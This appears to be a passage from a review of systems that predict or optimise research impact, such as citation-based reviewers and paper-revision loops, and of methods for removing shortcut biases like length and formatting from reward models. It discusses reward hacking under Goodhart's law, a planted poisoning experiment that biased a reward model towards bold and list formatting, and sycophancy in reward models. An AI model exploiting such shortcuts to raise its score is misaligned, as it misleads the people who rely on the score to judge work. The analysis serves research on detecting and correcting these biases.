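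Another weakness of the evaluation is that the three models answered the same question as the judge, which was to pick the abstract that would receive more citations. The researchers defend the method by noting that the models' vote identifies the better-cited paper in 84.4% of test pairs. But those pairs are real papers by people who were not trying to score well with a judge, whereas the ideas come from a model trained to do so. An abstract for research that nobody has done can also promise any result. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas experimentally, so the win rate shows only that the trained model writes abstracts that language models predict will be cited.

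Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, use citations to train a reviewer instead of a writer. They want to help editors find good papers that a conference rejected. Their model rates a paper *r* from 1 to 10, and its reward is

R = 10 − 1.8 × |*r* − *c*/5|, plus 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and *r* is at least 7

where *c* is the number of citations and *c*/5 cannot exceed 10. A paper with 20 citations therefore has a target rating of 4, and every paper with 50 or more has a target of 10. Nothing in the formula adjusts for the fact that some fields cite more than others.

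The model was trained on accepted papers and tested on 2,365 papers that were rejected and later published elsewhere. Its ratings correlated with citations at 0.612 across all 2,365 papers. On the 1,000 most cited, the correlation was 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the original reviewers' scores. The model rated 10.2% of the high-impact rejected papers at least 7, while human reviewers rated 1.8% of them that high.

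The human benchmark is questionable. When Rasool and colleagues divide the 1,000 papers into ten groups by citations, the average human rating is 5.32 in the most cited group and 5.06 in the least cited, with no steady trend in between. These flat averages are hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.492, so the size of the model's advantage is uncertain. Rasool and colleagues also leave a comparison with a simple metadata predictor for future work, so we cannot tell how much of the correlation a model could get from the topic and date alone.

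### Revising papers towards predicted impact

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) optimises real papers for predicted citations. One language model proposes a list of criteria, and another scores papers on each one. A regression then predicts citation counts from the scores, and the prediction error guides the next proposal. The data are 26,707 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, and the counts include only citations that a search engine classifies as influential.

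The best set of criteria had an average error of 1.92 citations, compared with about 2.65 for the best method based on numerical summaries of the papers. This result may be weaker than it appears, because the average paper in the dataset has 2.07 influential citations, so predicting zero for every paper would give an average error of 2.07. But Zhao and colleagues report an error of 5.3 for always predicting the average, and that error can't be more than twice the average, or 4.14 for this dataset. The test papers must therefore have more citations than the dataset as a whole, or the figures use different counts. In either case, we can't tell from the published numbers how good the criteria are.

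In the second stage, one language model edits a paper, another scores the new version on the discovered criteria, and the search continues from the best version so far. The prompt forbids changes to the results, and the software blocks edits to tables. The predicted score rose by 3.33 for borderline papers and 2.98 for clear rejections, but only 1.67 for clear acceptances.

People usually preferred the revisions too. Participants with machine learning experience compared the original and revised versions of 364 papers without knowing which was which, with three participants per paper. A majority preferred the revision for 287 papers (79%), and all three did for 174.

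This is the strongest human evidence that optimising a learned score can improve a manuscript. It concerns only presentation, since the research was the same in both versions, and Zhao and colleagues describe the feedback as focused on surface-level aspects such as writing style. It also does not show that the citation-based criteria were responsible, because the study used only the predicted score to compare the full system with a version without the criteria, and the full system had an obvious advantage on that score. Participants might have liked an ordinary language-model edit just as much. As in the earlier edit experiments, a preference for the new version can mean that the paper is clearer or that its style impresses readers. Zhao and colleagues concede that the editing model could have introduced small errors despite its instructions.

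| System | Reward or target | What it optimises | Check for shortcuts | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | simulated review score | whole papers with invented results | none in the main experiments | 4.8, against 5.5 for ICLR submissions |
| *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* | judge trained on citation pairs | titles and abstracts of new ideas | order, author, institution, topic | none |
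| Rasool and colleagues | citation count | a reviewer's ratings | none for field or metadata | none of the reviews |
| Zhao and colleagues | criteria that predict citations | the text of existing papers | no edits to tables | revision preferred for 79% of papers |

### Do citations remove the problem?

Using citation counts as labels avoids some of the shortcuts in acceptance data. A tired reviewer may reward a long paper, but other researchers are unlikely to cite it for its length. Author names that appear only in accepted papers are also less useful for predicting citations than for predicting acceptance.

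Other cues take their place, and topic is probably the most important. Rasool and colleagues list ten rejected papers that their model helped to identify, all about large language models or systems that combine them with images. These papers may well be good, but a model that gave high ratings to anything about language models would have found them too. A writer trained on such a reward would learn to choose fashionable subjects. Rasool and colleagues warn that misuse of their system could encourage citation-chasing. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* matches papers by subfield and date, which removes much of this cue, though a subfield can still contain both popular and neglected questions.

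A paper's age can be another cue. Rasool and colleagues say in one place that they counted citations over the same two years for every paper, and in another that they counted them over one to three years for the test papers and three to seven for the training papers. If the second description is right, older papers had longer to collect citations, and a model could gain accuracy by guessing a paper's age from its subject.

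A leak can remain when the label changes from acceptance to citation counts. Authors who post a paper on arXiv make its LaTeX source available and also make the paper easier to find. In a dataset that uses LaTeX where it exists, LaTeX commands would then be associated with higher citation counts as well as with acceptance. Rasool and colleagues take many of their papers from DeepReview-HF, which may have the same mixture of formats as the DeepReview data, but nobody has reported testing it for this leak.

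Citations and review scores also share many cues. The citation judge in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* picked the paper with higher review scores in 88.5% of ICLR pairs, although it had never trained on reviews. Each pair matched a paper from the top tenth of a year's ratings with one from the bottom tenth, so the figure would be much lower for typical papers. The judge may have learned something general about good research, but it is equally possible that reviewers and citing authors respond to similar topics and claims.

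Most importantly, the reward is a model's guess at citations from a title and abstract, or from the text of a paper, and a writer can raise that guess without producing anything useful. Real citations arrive years later and depend on whether other people can use the work. Zhao and colleagues make a related point by citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

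### The case for using a weak signal

A predictor can be useful without being a good judge of research, because even a rough prior estimate can correct a reviewer's systematic bias. Konan and colleagues tested this by telling a reviewing agent, Claude, to trust PaperScorer's prediction more when PaperScorer was more confident. Claude's accuracy on 500 ICLR papers rose from 63.0% to 70.6%, barely above the 70% it would have scored by always answering "reject".

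That comparison makes the result look worse than it is. The details show how the agent's verdicts changed.

| Verdict after receiving the prediction | Papers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed from accept to reject | 68 | 15 | 53 |
| Changed from reject to accept | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Unchanged | 392 | 280 | 280 |

The changes corrected a net 33 verdicts on the 350 rejected papers and 5 on the 150 accepted ones, raising accuracy by about nine points on rejected papers and three on accepted ones. With equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, the gain would be about six points. An agent that had merely learned to reject more papers would have done worse on the accepted ones, so PaperScorer's prediction carried information that the agent lacked.

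The agent added little, since PaperScorer alone scored 69.6%. Accuracy rose by 13 points on 2025 papers but only four on 2026 papers. PaperScorer had trained on other papers from both years, so the gain would probably be smaller at a conference whose decisions are not yet known.

Literature search is another reasonable use. Konan and colleagues took 148 difficult queries, found 200 candidate papers for each with a standard search method, and re-ranked them by a mixture of relevance and PaperScorer's score. With one of the search methods, this improved the share of correct papers found in the top ten by 8.7%. Cited papers are more likely to have been accepted, so a score that predicts acceptance helps even if it relies on length or layout.

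In both tests, the authors had finished their papers without access to PaperScorer, and the score was one input among several. The illustration with padded papers suggests that the score could remain useful in such settings even if some authors gamed it, since its correlation with quality was still 0.32 after half of the authors had added filler. Flaws in the score matter more in a training loop, which has no other input to correct them and can generate thousands of drafts to find what raises the score.

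## Methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts

Most work on correcting learned scores comes from the training of chat assistants, where the assistant soon learns to exploit a shortcut in the reward model. Three of the five methods below come from papers that tested only general preference models, which score answers to everyday questions, mathematics problems and the like, rather than models that score research.

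A general preference model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, in which people have marked the answer they prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, trained so that 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)) matches the chance that people prefer the first answer. People tend to prefer fuller answers, which also tend to be longer, so the model can learn to reward length itself. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, found that the absolute rank correlation between score and length averaged 0.29 across 33 such models. They cite earlier work in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement that existing reward models give assistants.

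### Balancing the training data

The simplest method is to balance the training set so that the shortcut no longer correlates with acceptance. Suppose a collection has 300 accepted and 200 rejected long papers, and 200 accepted and 300 rejected short ones. Dropping 100 of the long accepted papers and 100 of the short rejected ones leaves equal numbers of both outcomes at each length, so length alone doesn't predict acceptance. Weighting every long accepted paper and every short rejected paper by two thirds has the same effect without discarding any papers.

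People who build research predictors already balance or match their data on some features. Konan and colleagues balanced their ICLR collection within each year, and the citation judge's training pairs match papers by field and date. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tried to reduce reliance on length in a general preference model by giving less weight to pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and more weight to pairs in which the rejected answer was longer. Accuracy rose on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark.

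Deleting the suspicious pairs can lower accuracy. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, planted a bias by adding about 2% of false examples to 71,600 clean pairs. Each false example paired an answer with the same answer in bold type or as a list, and marked the formatted version as better. The trained model preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Without the false examples, these figures fell to 49.0% and 52.5%, but accuracy on the four parts of the RewardBench benchmark was 4 to 8 points lower. This loss is surprisingly large, since the removed pairs were few and all had false labels. The better answers in the benchmark may use more formatting, so the biased model would get some of them right for the wrong reason.

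### Subtracting what length predicts

Huang and colleagues correct the scores of a finished model without retraining it:

1. Score a large batch of answers and record the length of each.
2. For each answer, fit a line through the scores of answers of similar length, with the most weight on the closest ones. This is local regression, and the line gives the score that length alone predicts.
3. Subtract that prediction and compare what is left.

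Suppose a long answer scores 3.0 where answers of its length average 2.5, and a short answer scores 2.4 where answers of its length average 1.6. The long answer has the higher original score, but after subtracting the average for each length, the short answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.5.

Across the 33 models, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.11 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.0 points to a gain of 9.2. The average correlation with length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. The usual remedy, a fixed penalty per character, reduced it only to 0.209, partly because models use different scales. Huang and colleagues also trained assistants on the corrected scores in four set-ups, and win rates on a length-adjusted benchmark rose by 7 to 10 points. That benchmark is based on the same assumption as the method, that length does not in itself make a response better.

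The method assumes that, on average, true quality does not depend on length, which is doubtful for papers. For cases where the assumption fails, Huang and colleagues suggest multiplying the subtracted amount by a constant, which keeps part of the length signal. One cannot tell from the scores alone which constant is right.

### Penalising information about length

The method of Li and colleagues, called DIR, changes the training instead. It aims to reduce the mutual information between the model's output and a named attribute, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Unlike a correlation, this also covers relationships that are not straight lines. For length, it works as follows:

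1. Label each training pair according to whether the preferred answer is the longer one.
2. Train a small classifier to guess that label from the reward model's internal representation of the two answers.
3. Train the reward model on human preferences as usual, with an added penalty. The penalty is large when the classifier assigns a higher probability to a pair's own label than to labels taken from other pairs.
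4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3, so that the classifier keeps up as the representation changes.

DIR almost eliminated the planted formatting bias, with preferences of 51.2% for bold and 52.0% for lists. It reduced length bias much less, lowering the correlation between length and score only from 0.533 to 0.468. Length bias is probably harder to remove because length in ordinary preference data correlates with real differences between answers, whereas the formatting bias came from false examples with no link to quality.

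Several attributes can be penalised at once, but each penalty then works less well. In a test with planted flattery, Li and colleagues raised accuracy from 83.6% to 88.0% by penalising flattery alone, but only to 85.6% when they also penalised length.

### Editing the internal representation

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) look for the shortcut inside a trained model. To study length, they took school mathematics problems and generated a concise correct answer to each, then a padded version of the same answer. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before it computes a score. The researchers averaged the representations of the padded and concise answers separately, and the difference between the two averages gave a direction that represents padding. They then removed the part of every representation that lies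 along this direction. For example, if a representation were (3, 4) and the padding direction were (1, 0), the edited version would be (0, 4).

On an older reward model with a strong length bias, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across five models on the RewardBench2 benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this no significant loss, though their test allowed for a drop of up to five points. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

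The edit also reduced biases related to an answer's position and expressions of uncertainty. It failed for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. The five models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases where they could otherwise identify the right answer, and no edit reduced this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or doing other damage. Fein and colleagues conclude that the method works for simple biases but not for those entangled with useful signals. In models that predict paper acceptance, reliance on the presence of an appendix may be a simple bias, but reliance on an impression of thoroughness is probably entangled with useful signals.

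### Training on pairs that differ only in presentation

The last method trains the model to give a paper and a padded or reworded copy of it the same score, for example by adding the squared difference between the two scores to the training loss. Real differences between papers stay in the data, so a long paper with many experiments can still outscore a short one.

Li and colleagues created a strong bias with false example pairs that made up about 2% of the training set. Correctly labelled pairs might remove a bias just as efficiently, but the experiment did not test this.

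Pairs that present the same content in different styles also supply information that ordinary comparisons lack. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proved this for general language models prompted to compare answers. In its model, the judge's preference depends on an answer's apparent quality θ + *cx*, where θ is true quality, *x* is 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one, and *c* is the judge's bias. Lowering *c* by 0.5 and raising the true quality of every wordy answer by 0.5 changes no prediction, so no number of ordinary comparisons can separate bias from quality. Multiplying the comparisons by 26 added no information about *c* in any of 48 tests. Once the same content appeared in both a wordy and a terse version, the two versions shared one θ, and the data could determine the bias.

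It is hard to rewrite a paper without changing its meaning. In Yang and Wang (2026), *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, a language model rewrote 28 whole papers, and none passed the checks for unchanged meaning. The rewrites altered hedges or novelty claims, or presented intentions as achievements. When single paragraphs were rewritten instead, 70.5% of the edits passed.

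### When a correction removes too much

Longer papers often contain more experiments, so part of the link between length and acceptance reflects the research itself. The numbers in this table are invented. In the example, committees respond mainly to experiments but raise the acceptance rate of any long paper by 10 percentage points, and the predictor's original score for a paper is the acceptance rate of its group.

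| Invented group | Papers | Acceptance rate (original score) | Score with all length signal removed | Score with only length's own effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, few experiments | 300 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Short, many experiments | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Long, few experiments | 100 | 30% | 0 | 20 |
| Long, many experiments | 300 | 70% | 40 | 60 |

If committees accept 60% of long papers and 30% of short ones, removing all association with length takes 30 points off every long paper's predicted chance of acceptance. A long paper with many experiments then drops from 70 to 40, while a short paper with equally many stays at 60. Length itself accounted for only 10 of the 30 points. Subtracting just those 10 leaves long papers with a higher average score (50 against 30), which is appropriate because they tend to have more experiments. Finding the right correction requires measuring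 the experiments in each paper, so that long and short papers with similar experiments can be compared.

Xu and colleagues found that correcting for surface features of text helped general language models on one task and hurt them on another. On questions where the worse answer was written to look attractive, a correction for length and format, fitted with human labels, raised agreement with people from 0.58 to 0.86. On news summaries, where people gave longer summaries higher ratings, a length correction lowered the share of the best summaries found by the method, from 0.52 to 0.43.

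One proposed method is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply a correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the original scores do. With ten or more comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but with 40 comparisons it allowed only 59% of the useful ones. For papers, the trusted comparisons would have to come from careful expert judgement of the research, because conference decisions contain the biases in question.

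Fein and colleagues found over-correction in several recent, widely used reward models. The developers had tried to remove the models' tendency to favour long answers, but the models now penalise long correct answers and sometimes score a short wrong answer higher.

### Choosing a correction for an acceptance predictor

The right correction depends on which kind of shortcut is present.

| Shortcut | Suitable correction | Expected effect on accuracy |
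|---|---|---|
| Dataset leak | clean the data, or balance it on the leaked feature | falls on the old test set, not on new submissions |
| Quality proxy | train on padded and unpadded versions, or subtract part of the signal | should fall little on ordinary papers |
| Reviewer-swaying feature | either of the same two, with the amount set by a human experiment | falls on real decisions, even if the score measures quality better |

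Judging the correction in the last row by its accuracy would make a successful one look like a failure. Language models prompted to review papers are slightly easier to correct. Gao and colleagues found that these models gave longer manuscripts higher scores in a way that did not match human reviewers' scores. Subtracting only the part of the length effect that exceeds the human trend would at least remove the bias that human reviewers do not share.

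All five methods also require someone to identify the shortcut first, which is hard for shortcuts like the layout leak in the ICLR 2024 papers. Even after a method removes a feature, the model can use other features correlated with it.

Apart from balancing by year or field, no published study seems to have applied these methods to length or another surface feature in a predictor of research quality. The closest work mostly measures biases. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that paraphrasing the better of two ideas barely changed its models' accuracy, but all except one of the models had a strong bias towards newer ideas on the easiest pairs. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) reduced a bias in a model that ranks papers. After the model was trained on comparisons, a paper's place in the input no longer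 correlated significantly with its rank. Input order has no connection with a paper's quality, so removing its effect doesn't carry the risk that removing the effect of length does.

### What an evaluation should report

A baseline trained only on simple features shows how much of a predictor's performance those features could supply, provided both are tested on the same papers with the same measure. Yang and Wang trained a logistic regression on word frequencies and document counts, using PaperScorer's ICLR training papers. On 1,667 test papers it had an AUC of 0.700, slightly below the 0.720 of the three-billion-parameter text version of PaperScorer. Word frequencies reflect topic as well as style, so this baseline does not test surface features alone.

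The evaluation should also include a venue and a year absent from the training data, and report AUC and separate accuracies for accepted and rejected papers. This is especially important after a correction, because removing an artefact of one collection should lower accuracy on that collection while accuracy elsewhere stays the same or rises.

Comparing a paper's scores before and after neutral edits can reveal reliance on shortcuts. Yang and Wang tested two PaperScorer text models this way, using 3,323 checked paragraph rewrites of 199 papers. The scores moved by an average of 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100, and adding a single space moved them about half as much. Choosing the rewrite the predictor scored highest out of five raised the score by less than two points. These results suggest that wording has little effect on the scores, but the rewrites kept most counts of figures, equations and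 citations fixed, so the test should be repeated with several pages of padding. Separate marks for soundness and clarity would help here, and the prompted reviewers in *Style over Substance?* (2026) already give them.

An evaluation also needs edits that should lower the score, because a predictor that ignores every change would pass a test that used only neutral edits. Yang and Wang deleted the paragraphs reporting one result from each of 93 papers and compared this with deleting a similar amount of background text. They found no detectable difference in either model's score. The test is weak because six of the 20 deletions they inspected also left the paper incoherent, and the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as that of an ordinary rewrite.
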